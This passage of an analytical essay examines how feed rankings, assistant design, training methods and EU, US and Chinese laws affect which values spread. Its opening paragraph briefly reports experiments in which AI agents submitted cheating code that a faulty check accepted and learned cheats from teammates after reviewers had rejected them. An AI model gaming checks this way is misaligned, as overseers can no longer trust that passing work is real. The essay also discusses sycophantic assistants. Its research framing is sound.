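The experiments with agents show selection more clearly, and it didn't always favour harmful patterns. In Vaid's teams, honest code competed with cheats, and a faulty check gave the cheats an advantage by accepting them. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments, harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones, probably because developers had trained many of the models to refuse them. People set the conditions that decided which variant did better in both cases, although Vaid's agents could still learn a cheat from a teammate after a reviewer had rejected it.

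## Which product designs keep reach from deciding what people adopt?

The people who build feeds and assistants can change many of the conditions under which values compete. A platform can affect reach by ranking posts differently. An assistant's developer can affect adoption by having the assistant ask users what they think before it answers, and can affect what the assistant passes on by changing how it learns. Researchers have tested new rankings much more thoroughly than the other two changes.

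### Approval from people who disagree

Bridging-based ranking orders items by approval from people who usually disagree. The best-known example is Community Notes, X's fact-checking programme, which opened to the public in 2021. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. X shows a note to everyone only if users across political lines rate it helpful.

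The algorithm predicts each rating from four parts, which *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) sets out as

r̂ = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is how readily people in general rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how much more generous user *u* is than average. The algorithm also uses the ratings to place each user and note on a scale of disagreement, at f_u and f_n. The product of these two numbers is positive when the user and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, i_n, is the part of the note's helpfulness that raters' generosity and side don't explain. X publishes a note if i_n is at least 0.40.

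In an invented example, 80 raters lean one way (f_u = 1) and 20 lean the other way (f_u = −1). All are equally generous, and μ is 0.3.

| Invented note | Helpful ratings from the 80 | Helpful ratings from the 20 | Helpful ratings overall | Score (i_n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0.20 |
| Bridging note | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.45 |

A simple vote would favour the partisan note, but the algorithm publishes the other note. In this simplified case, the score is the average of the two sides' approval rates minus 0.3, so the larger side can't win just by having more voters.

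The real algorithm also lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), it is as if every note began with about nine extra ratings that count for nothing. If a note's ratings average r̄ after subtracting the other parts of the formula, its score after *k* ratings is roughly

i_n = k × r̄ / (k + 8.97)

A note that averages 0.60 therefore needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40, and one that averages 0.45 needs 72. This requirement protects against luck and small organised groups, but it also keeps many notes hidden. *Needs More Ratings* counts 529,847 notes that pass every other check in the core algorithm and fail only on the score. One more "helpful" rating from someone on the note's side can lower its score, because the formula attributes that support to partisanship.

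*Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that X gives each user and note only one position, to avoid fitting the model to noise. So in a country divided by both party and religion, a note could please both parties while being unfair to one religion. Organised groups could also try to cheat, for example by building rating histories that make their members look like opponents and then all approving the same note. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) examines coordinated manipulation of this kind of algorithm and mentions that X has added defences, such as looking for groups of users who rate together.

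Bridging is better at stopping one faction from dominating than at finding values that benefit people, because both sides can agree on something harmful. If both parties in a country accept slavery, an abolitionist's post will score badly even though it is right.

### What happened when researchers re-ranked feeds

Community Notes selects notes rather than posts, so it can't show what would happen if a platform ranked whole feeds differently. Researchers can test this with browser extensions, without a platform's help. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment on X mentioned earlier, which involved 1,256 Americans. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including partisan hostility and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that expressed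 at least four. These made up about a tenth of the average feed.

After three days with their normal feeds, some participants spent a week with these posts moved far down, and others with more of them added. On a 100-degree scale, those who saw fewer felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a control group did (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than a separate control group. Seeing fewer also made people about 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale while they were using X, but the effect on emotions had disappeared by the final survey. Most people didn't notice any change in their feeds, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

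Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They randomly assigned 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X to either their normal feeds or one of five new rankings. The experiment lasted six months, during and after the 2024 US election. The table gives effects on affective polarization in standard deviations.

| Ranking | What it changed | Effect on affective polarization |
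|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | No clear effect |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults and outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which, for example, liberals took conservative positions | No clear effect |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both parties would value | No clear effect |
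| Add News | Added news from 95 credible and politically varied sources | −0.044 |

Across all five, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees. That is roughly how much the gap has grown every two and a half years in the United States. Part of the change came from people cooling towards their own party. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100, but wellbeing, knowledge of the news, empathy for opponents and support for partisan violence did not detectably change.

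The polarization result only just passed the usual test of statistical significance, and the researchers tested ten main outcomes, so it could be luck. But all five estimates were in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues had found an effect of similar size. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a whole platform changed its ranking, since people would have a reason to write less divisive posts. The researchers also couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

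Diverse Approval was the closest to Community Notes, so it is a little discouraging that it had no clear effect. But it relied on a model's predictions of what average Republicans and Democrats would like, whereas Community Notes uses ratings from real people who disagree.

Users' experiences became slightly worse overall, by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news upset people, or that the new posts displaced ones from accounts they followed. So these rankings may have benefited society a little without benefiting their users.

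### Ranking by what users say they want

A platform can instead ask some users whether they want to see posts like the ones in their feed, train a model to predict the answers, and include the predictions in each post's score. YouTube has long used survey answers in its rankings, according to *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity* (2024).

Platforms could add this to engagement-based ranking instead of replacing it. In the earlier example of Ana's feed, the stranger's insult scored 1.39 and her friend's post 0.44. Suppose Ana has a 90% chance of saying she wants more posts like her friend's and a 10% chance of saying so about the insult. Her friend's post would then come first if a yes counted as about 1.2 likes, even if a reply still counted as 27.

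Few people answer surveys, though, and those who do may describe themselves too favorably. They may also want things that are bad for others. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked feeds by what users said they wanted, the feeds still included attacks on political opponents. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, adding news reduced polarization but made people's experiences worse, which suggests that a ranking that reduces polarization won't always satisfy users.

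A product can also let users choose which values shape their feeds. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a tool that lets people re-rank their feeds by 78 qualities, such as wisdom and usefulness. But anyone who never opens the settings still gets the platform's ranking.

### Thinking before sharing

People who see a post in their feed don't have to accept it or pass it on. An accuracy prompt asks them to judge whether a headline is accurate before they decide what to share. The idea is that people often share false stories because they aren't thinking about accuracy at the time. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that in earlier research on political headlines, these prompts reduced sharing of false headlines relative to true ones. The prompt can be about an unrelated headline, so a platform doesn't need to know which stories are false.

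Prompts may work less well for entertainment news, which people share partly for fun. Prompts also address sharing rather than belief, so someone who decides not to repost a false story may still believe it.

A related method uses short videos to teach people to recognise manipulation. In a large experiment on YouTube, videos about false choices between two options had the largest average effect, 0.13 on a standard scale for comparing proportions, which is like raising a success rate from 50% to about 56%. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) put this effect into a model of sharing on Twitter and also found small effects, even on the generous assumption that the lesson lasted a month.

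Neither method transfers easily to values. "Put your parents before your career" is neither accurate nor inaccurate, so thinking about accuracy won't help anyone judge it. A prompt could instead ask people whether they would want a friend to live by it, but that prompt would need its own trial.

### Assistants that leave the decision to the user

Assistants have more opportunity to help people think about values because they can ask questions. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses to train its models, includes the aim of "fostering independent thinking over reliance on Claude". Anthropic reasons that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. The company wants to avoid "excessive dependence on AI or a homogenization of views". By default, Claude should give balanced information on political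 questions and not volunteer political opinions.

OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec, which it has reorganised around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, October 2026). One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves".

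These aims can conflict with what a user wants. Suppose an exhausted man asks an assistant to just tell him whether to move his mother into a care home. If the assistant asks for his reasons, that may help him decide, or it may feel like a refusal to help. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

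OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). Anthropic says on its web page for *Claude's Constitution* that Claude may not always live up to the document, and promises to be open about the differences. Anthropic also lets businesses that build products on Claude turn off balanced perspectives, for example to help people practise debating.

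Independent evidence on whether models comply is mostly indirect. *Deflecting the Value Compass*, for example, found a temporary shift in people's values, but that could happen even if models follow their rules, since even a balanced conversation can change what someone is thinking about. A better test would randomly assign people with a moral question to an ordinary assistant, one that presents several views, or one that asks for their reasons first. Some weeks later, researchers would ask everyone a related question without any assistant, and compare the groups on how well people could explain their answers and how much the answers varied.

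Asking users for their own ideas first might work better than presenting several views. If *Reactive Writers* is right, three good suggestions could crowd out a user's own ideas as easily as one. Adding good reasons to each view may not help much either, since good reasons made no difference in Landes and colleagues' experiment.

### Varied answers and filtered training data

Training can also make a model's answers more varied. A model trained only to maximise approval gives nearly everyone the same kind of answer, even if another scores almost as well. One standard remedy is to reward the model for average approval plus β times its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. This reward is highest when the model gives each answer with probability proportional to e^(r/β), where *r* is the answer's approval score. The table applies this formula to three invented answers to someone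 asking how to live.

| Invented answer | Approval | How often the model gives it, β = 0.05 | How often the model gives it, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put your career first | 0.6 | 88% | 59% |
| Put your family first | 0.5 | 12% | 36% |
| Cut off anyone who disagrees with you | 0.1 | 0.004% | 5% |

Putting more weight on variety gives the family answer a fairer chance, but it also makes the worst answer appear in about one conversation in 20, up from about one in 25,000. A developer would need some other way to remove bad answers, and would again have to decide which ones are bad.

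An assistant can also provide variety in two ways. If it gives each user one of several answers at random, the population hears many views but each person hears only one. If it gives everyone the same balanced summary, each person hears several views, but with the same wording and omissions as everyone else. *Memetic Capture* proposes a minimum level of variety for widely used AI systems, relative to the variety of human culture. This minimum would probably have to combine both kinds of variety, and it would require a way to tell a new value from a new wording of an old one.

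Developers can also try to stop a harmful pattern from returning through training data by removing text such as Sydney transcripts or the seeds of Spiral personas before training a new model. But a filter that catches 99% of 10,000 copies still leaves 100, and two bogus papers were enough to spread the invented eye disease. A stricter filter would also remove news reports and warnings, which a model needs in order to recognise the pattern. Filtering also wouldn't help if the model later found the text by searching the web.

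It may take less work to warn the model. The short warning in Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments worked against texts meant to make agents copy them, but a warning might not work against a value that spreads just because many people have written about it approvingly.

### Voting on which value is wiser

All these designs leave open which values should spread. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) propose asking people which values are wiser instead of which are most popular. They reject bridging for this purpose because they think it finds "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge" and would ignore what people learn as they grow older or face new situations.

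In their method, participants choose a difficult question that someone might ask a chatbot, such as a Christian girl asking what to do about a possible abortion. GPT-4 then interviews them about how it should respond. If they answer with a slogan, it asks about choices they have made themselves and what they paid attention to. It turns the answers into a "values card". Someone who starts with "pro-choice", for example, might end up with a card about helping the girl make her own choice without imposing an agenda.

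Participants then read stories, also written by GPT-4, about a person who moves from one value to another, and say whether the person became wiser. One value counts as wiser than another in a given situation if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other. This is because the wiser value clarifies what mattered about the other or balances it against something else. When most participants agree, the researchers draw an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one. The cards and arrows form a "moral graph".

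They find the wisest values with PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages. An arrow counts for more if it comes from a value that other arrows point to. Suppose three values point to A, A points to D, and two other values point to E. If each value passes on the usual 85% of its score, D scores 0.60, A scores 0.53 and E scores 0.41. D scores highest with only one arrow because people judged it wiser than A, which was itself judged wiser than three other values.

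Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 people representative of the United States by age, sex and politics. The process took about 15 minutes, and 97% of participants produced a values card. The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop, where people had judged A wiser than B, B wiser than C, and so on back to A. Afterwards, 89% felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had been placed fairly, even if it hadn't won. People whose first answers were slogans felt as well represented as everyone else.

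Participants thought it wiser for an assistant to help users put their own understanding into words than to give them a list of different viewpoints.

The agreement among participants is impressive, but it covers only how a chatbot should talk to a girl who is considering an abortion, which is much easier to agree on than whether abortion is wrong. The stories may also have increased agreement, because the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. If people approve of any change that comes with a good story, the method selects for persuasive stories, much as a feed selects for engaging posts. Researchers could check this by having GPT-4 write equally good stories for changes in both directions and counting how often people approve of both.

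The evidence that the method finds expertise is also limited. A value common among women who had considered an abortion, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank results as more people took part, but fell slightly when the researchers counted direct votes. That is encouraging, but it is only one value, and it came up in 22% of 60 conversations. In another test, participants chose values from other scenarios about as often as values from their own (38.3% and 38.2% of the times they saw them). The researchers take this as a sign that the values apply widely, but it could also mean that the cards are vague enough to suit any situation.

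The 2024 paper didn't test a model trained on the graph, so it couldn't show whether people would like such a model or be better off using it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) extends the method to markets and democratic institutions. The method remains the most direct attempt to select values by what people endorse on reflection, but it would have to work where people disagree more deeply about ethics than Americans do.

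### Any measure can become a target

All these methods replace engagement with another measure, and people who want reach will learn to score well on it. Suppose a post's bridging score is its real benefit plus an unrelated amount from tricks, such as a token compliment to the other party. At first the amount from tricks varies half as much as benefit does, so the score has a correlation of 0.89 with benefit. The highest-scoring of 100 posts would then be about 2.2 standard deviations more beneficial than average. If people get better at the tricks until the amount from them varies three times as much as benefit, the correlation falls to 0.32 and the highest-scoring post would be about 0.8 standard deviations more beneficial than average.

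In this example the measure remains useful because the tricks themselves do no harm. It could become worse than useless if the tricks were harmful, for instance if authors stopped mentioning real injustices because one side didn't want to hear about them. Small trials can't detect this, since authors don't adapt to them. The moral graph could also attract organised groups who want their own value to win. Klingefjord and colleagues tested it only with ordinary participants and left resistance to hackers and other sophisticated attackers for later work.

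Somebody also has to choose the measure. One of the eight attitudes in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment was biased evaluation of politicised facts, and recognising it requires deciding what an unbiased evaluation would be. The legal scholar Yuval Shany and three colleagues describe Claude's constitution as an attempt to instil the values Anthropic wants Claude to follow (Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). Anthropic worries about making people's views too similar, but one document that guides millions of conversations could have that effect even if everything in it is sensible.

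This is a good reason to publish the measure and let outsiders test it, but a poor reason to keep engagement-based ranking. Weighting a reply 27 times as heavily as a like is also a choice about what should spread, and the people who made that choice were not trying to promote values that benefit users.

### Who would lose reach or money?

The trials give some idea of what better rankings would cost platforms. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, people spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Piccardi and colleagues found no clear change in time spent, likes or reposts on X, though their study could have missed a small one. So a platform might be able to reduce polarization slightly without losing much advertising revenue. The other costs in the table are mostly guesses based on how each design works.

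| Design | Who would probably lose |
|---|---|
| Bridging-based ranking | Authors and campaigns that appeal to only one side |
| Ranking by stated wishes | Authors of posts that people answer but regret seeing, and platforms if users scroll less |
| Accuracy prompts | Publishers of false stories, and platforms if people share less |
| Assistants that ask for reasons | Developers whose users prefer a quick or flattering answer |
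| Varied answers | Developers, if the extra answers are less popular, and groups whose values are now the default |
| Filtered training data | Developers, who pay for the filtering, and authors whose work the filter removes by mistake |
| The moral graph | Businesses that want one-sided persuasion, and people whose values others judge less wise |

Companies that make assistants may face the hardest commercial choice. People were less satisfied with Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first assistant, and one that answers a question with a question could be even more annoying. A company could offer this as an opt-in setting with little risk to its revenue, but the people most likely to turn it on are those who already like to think for themselves.

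## What can laws and public institutions do?

A company that makes its assistant less flattering may lose users to a rival that doesn't. A law requiring both companies to make the change could remove that disadvantage. But a government with the power to decide which values benefit people could also use it to protect itself. Before the American Civil War, several Southern states made it a crime to circulate abolitionist writing, which their lawmakers considered a danger to the public.

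### The free-expression objection

People can object on these grounds and still believe that some values are better than others, as long as they think governments judge values badly or care too much about the outcome to judge them fairly. In the United States the objection also has legal force. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts under its own content standards as expression that the First Amendment protects. The Court left open whether this also applies to feeds that respond only to what users do, as pure engagement-based ranking roughly does.

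Lawmakers can partly avoid choosing which values should win by regulating processes instead. They can restrict how a platform ranks posts, ban manipulation, require chatbots to identify themselves, or give researchers access to data. Supporters of such rules also point out that companies already influence which values spread, so a lack of regulation doesn't leave the choice to the public.

This reply is good but incomplete, because some processes are harmful only when combined with certain content. The European Union has faced this difficulty with TikTok.

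### Europe's rules on feeds

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Articles 34 and 35 require these companies to assess and effectively reduce the risks their services create, including those from recommender systems. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

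On 6 November 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's "For You" feed breaks these rules by leading people into "rabbit holes" of similar videos. EU officials called the finding their first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to users' explicit preferences and to stop relying on viewing time (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate".

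The case is about repetition, since each video may be harmless and within TikTok's rules. But the Commission must still decide which repetition is harmful. Its examples are sadness, isolation and body image, and a similar case about repeated football videos seems unlikely. Hearing other people describe their grief might also help a grieving teenager. So even a rule about process can require a judgement about content, though a much narrower one than deciding which values people should hold.

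TikTok's risk report shows how hard such duties are to enforce. According to Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, the company says it avoids recommending a series of similar videos on certain themes, but not how much repetition it tolerates. It rates the remaining risk as "Medium", based partly on how many rule-breaking videos it removes. If 40 of the 100 videos in someone's feed are about despair and only one of those breaks the rules, removing it still leaves 39 out of 99. Isola argues that TikTok should instead measure how often, and for how long, people get harmful sequences of videos.

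Earlier in 2026, the Commission issued two other sets of preliminary findings against TikTok, one on the protection of minors and the other on addictive design, including infinite scroll, which the Commission thinks can put users into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In July it made similar findings about autoplay and infinite scroll on Facebook and Instagram (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*). Since these findings are preliminary, there is no evidence yet of how any resulting design changes would affect users.

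The process is also slow. The Commission opened its TikTok investigation more than two years before the November findings, and the recommender has presumably changed many times since. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, Dittmer (2026) calls for clear, binding design rules. These would be quicker to apply, but companies might find it easier to follow the wording of a rule while evading its purpose.

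The DSA also requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests. Platforms don't have to make that feed the default. In October 2025 a Dutch court ordered Meta to stop its apps from switching users back to the profiled feed after they had chosen the other one. Meta said it would appeal.

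Even without profiling, a feed could favour whatever spreads most easily. TikTok's version, for example, shows videos that are popular locally and worldwide. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment suggests that switching away from a ranked feed may not undo its effects on people who have used it for years, because they keep following the accounts they found through it.

The DSA's rules on research may matter more. Since October 2025, vetted researchers have been able to request internal data from the largest platforms to study risks to society. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Data access doesn't change anyone's feed, but without it outsiders have to rely on browser extensions and the companies' own reports.

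The Commission proposed a further law, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that it would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their "economic behaviour". The DSA has a similar ban for online platforms only, while the new one would cover every business with an online interface, which should include companies that sell chat assistants. Businesses would also have to let people turn off features such as autoplay. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on the proposal.

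*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) notes that the proposed act counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". A design that manipulates people into scrolling for another hour could therefore be illegal even if they buy nothing. But the law would protect people only as consumers. If an assistant left someone caring less about their neighbours without affecting what they bought or how long they used it, the act's ban on manipulative design probably wouldn't apply.

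### Manipulation and companion chatbots

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but the ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

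A chatbot designed to talk lonely pensioners out of their savings could meet all these conditions. An assistant that makes 100 million people slightly more career-minded almost certainly doesn't, because no one person suffers a significant harm that a court could trace to it. Most effects measured in experiments on assistants are of this small, widespread kind.

US states have concentrated on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide, and at least every three hours they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. An early version of the bill would also have restricted unpredictable rewards that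 keep users coming back, but legislators removed that restriction. New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires regular reminders and a procedure for suicidal users.

These laws may save lives, but they probably do little about values. Experiments by Landes and colleagues suggest that people won't necessarily discount advice when reminded that it comes from a machine.

The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would go further for minors. It would set a minimum age of 15 for opening social media accounts, with limited accounts under parental control from 13 (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*). Article 14 would forbid chatbots that minors can use from simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, these chatbots could reuse information from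 a minor's earlier conversations only for safety.

In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) doubts that providers can tell in advance when attachment will become dependency. For example, a chatbot that remembers a child was lonely yesterday and says it missed them may be comforting once but harmful over a year. Roeingh also notes that the legal article doesn't expressly cover how developers train models, although training on users' approval can produce the agreeable behaviour that makes a chatbot feel like a friend. The law could therefore forbid this behaviour without restricting the training that selects for it.

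### China's rules on human-like AI

China already restricts some forms of AI flattery. Its measures on human-like interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026 and apply to AI that imitates human personality to offer continuing emotional interaction. The prohibited activities listed in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) include catering to users excessively, inducing dependency and damaging their real relationships, and using emotional manipulation to push users into unreasonable decisions that harm them. Providers must remind users of the time every two hours and can't offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. They also may not make replacing social contact a goal of their service, according to a translation of the full text in シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

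The measures exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants and education, unless the service involves continuing emotional interaction. They might therefore not cover someone who asks a work assistant whether to leave a marriage. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticises the definitions and says it is unclear which companies the measures regulate.

The fines are tiny, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000). By comparison, TikTok's parent company reportedly hoped to reach $186 billion in revenue in 2025, and 6% of that would be about $11 billion. But Chinese authorities can also order a service to stop. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three of the country's major AI platforms, had recently announced they were suspending their AI agent features. This suggests the rules may have affected what companies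 offer, but it isn't evidence that users became less dependent.

The same measures also illustrate the free-expression objection. They forbid content that violates "socialist core values" or incites the overthrow of the socialist system, and require training data to conform to those values. The broader rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold the same values (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2024). The official list includes honesty and friendliness, which few people would reject. But the state decides what violates these values, and people can't use these services to argue that the state is wrong.

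*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares American laws with a draft of the Chinese measures and describes the difference as one of principle. American law mostly treats AI as a neutral tool, lets users decide what kind of relationship they want with it, and intervenes in extreme cases such as suicide. The Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable and calls for developers to build values into the product. The American approach doesn't fully account for how much a product can change what its users want, but the Chinese one makes it harder to discover that an official value is harming people. Other countries could copy the Chinese ban on flattery without the list of approved values.

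The table shows which part of a value's spread each rule mainly affects.

| Rule | Who it covers | Status in December 2026 | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, risk duties | Largest platforms and search engines | In force, with preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta | Reach |
| DSA, feed without profiling | The same | In force | Reach, for people who choose it |
| DSA, data for researchers | The same | In force | Neither, but it helps outsiders measure both |
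| AI Act, ban on manipulation | AI systems in the EU | In force | Adoption, in cases of significant harm |
| California and New York laws | Companion chatbots | In force | Mostly neither |
| China's human-like AI measures | Emotional AI services | In force | Adoption, and which values models may express |
| Digital Fairness Act | Businesses that deal with consumers | Proposed | Mainly reach, by limiting compulsive use |
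| EU KIDS Act | Services that minors can use | Proposed | Reach (age limits) and adoption (chatbot design) |

### Would more competition help?

Governments could also try to prevent a few companies from setting the defaults for everyone. Suppose each assistant shifts its users' answers about some value by a random amount, positive or negative, with a standard deviation of σ. Across the whole population, the average shift then has a standard deviation of

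σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)H)

Here *H* is the sum of the squared market shares, a measure of concentration that competition authorities already use, and ρ is the correlation between different companies' shifts. With one company, *H* is 1 and the population shifts as much as that company's users do. With four equal companies whose shifts are uncorrelated, *H* is 0.25 and the typical shift is half as large.

If the correlation is 0.5, however, four companies reduce the typical shift only to 79% of σ, and twenty companies to 72%. Competition cancels out only the quirks that companies don't share, and models that learn from similar text and similar approval ratings probably share many. Competition for users could also increase flattery, so breaking up a dominant company might make assistants more sycophantic.

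Competition works better if people can leave easily. Interoperability lets users of one service communicate with users of another, so nobody has to stay on a platform because their friends are there. The EU's Digital Markets Act, as adopted in 2022, requires this of the largest messaging services but not of social feeds. Utah passed a law in 2025 that extends the idea to social media and was due to take effect in July 2026. For AI assistants, the equivalent might be a right for users to take their conversation history to a competitor.

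A related proposal would separate ranking from hosting. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues suggested in 2020 that independent companies, which they called middleware, could rank or label content on the big platforms. A church, a newspaper or a university could offer a feed, and users would pick one. The social network Bluesky already lets people choose feeds that other users have built. This answers the free-expression objection well, because no government or single company decides what spreads. It also lets people choose a ranking when they are calm, instead of having the platform infer one from their behavior, including their angry replies.

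But most people keep the default feed, and some would choose one that makes them despise their neighbours. An outside service might also need to see posts by a user's friends, who haven't agreed to share them with it. Making everyone choose from a short list when they join would reduce reliance on the default, but someone would have to decide which feeds to include.

Governments could also pay for assistants that don't need to maximise use, much as some pay for public broadcasters. Swiss public institutions released an open language model, Apertus, in 2025, which shows that such bodies can build one. An assistant like this would need protection from ministers, such as a fixed budget, an independent board and published training rules. It would also need users, but Naveed and Fain's results suggest that an assistant that puts accuracy first might attract few. Even then, researchers could compare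 its users with those of commercial assistants.

### Measuring whether any of this works

Researchers need to measure both the spread and the benefit of values to tell whether a law has made the covariance between the two more positive. That requires records of what AI systems express and what people value over the same years.

Auditors could give every major AI model the same requests for advice at each release, in several languages and wordings, and record which values the answers favour. They would need to keep some requests secret, or developers could train models to do well on the audit. They would also need access to old versions, because they couldn't ask a deleted model new questions. To audit feeds, they would need to know which posts people saw, as well as which they liked.

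Repeated surveys of people, such as the World Values Survey, which began in 1981, provide useful history but mostly question different people each time. Measuring how people adopt and abandon values requires asking the same people every few months and recording, with their consent, which assistants and feeds they use. The questions should cover subjects they haven't discussed with an AI, choices that require sacrifice, their wellbeing, and whether they endorse their values on reflection.

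Even good records wouldn't separate AI's effect on values from other influences, so the programme would also need experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations at the usual significance level, a trial needs about 15.7/*d*² people in each of two groups. The better rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had effects of about 0.04 standard deviations, and detecting effects that small would require about 9,800 people per group. Asking everyone the same questions beforehand would roughly halve that number if earlier and later answers had a correlation of 0.7. Assigning whole towns instead of individuals could double the number needed.

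A trial of that size is expensive for a university but small for a platform with millions of users. Regulators could get much of the evidence by staggering the changes they require. If TikTok has to stop ranking by viewing time, for example, the Commission could ask it to make the change in some randomly chosen regions six months before the others, and to let independent researchers survey people in both groups.

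A government could use a database of what citizens value to punish dissent. The researchers should therefore be independent of the state and the companies, publish only group results, and let people withdraw their data. They should also choose more than one measure of benefit in advance, so that the results do not depend on a single official definition.

Existing rules require much less data than this. China's safety assessments must cover a service's number of users, their ages and how long they use it. Starting in July 2027, California will require annual reports on users' suicidal thoughts. No rule in the table requires anyone to find out whether users' values have changed.
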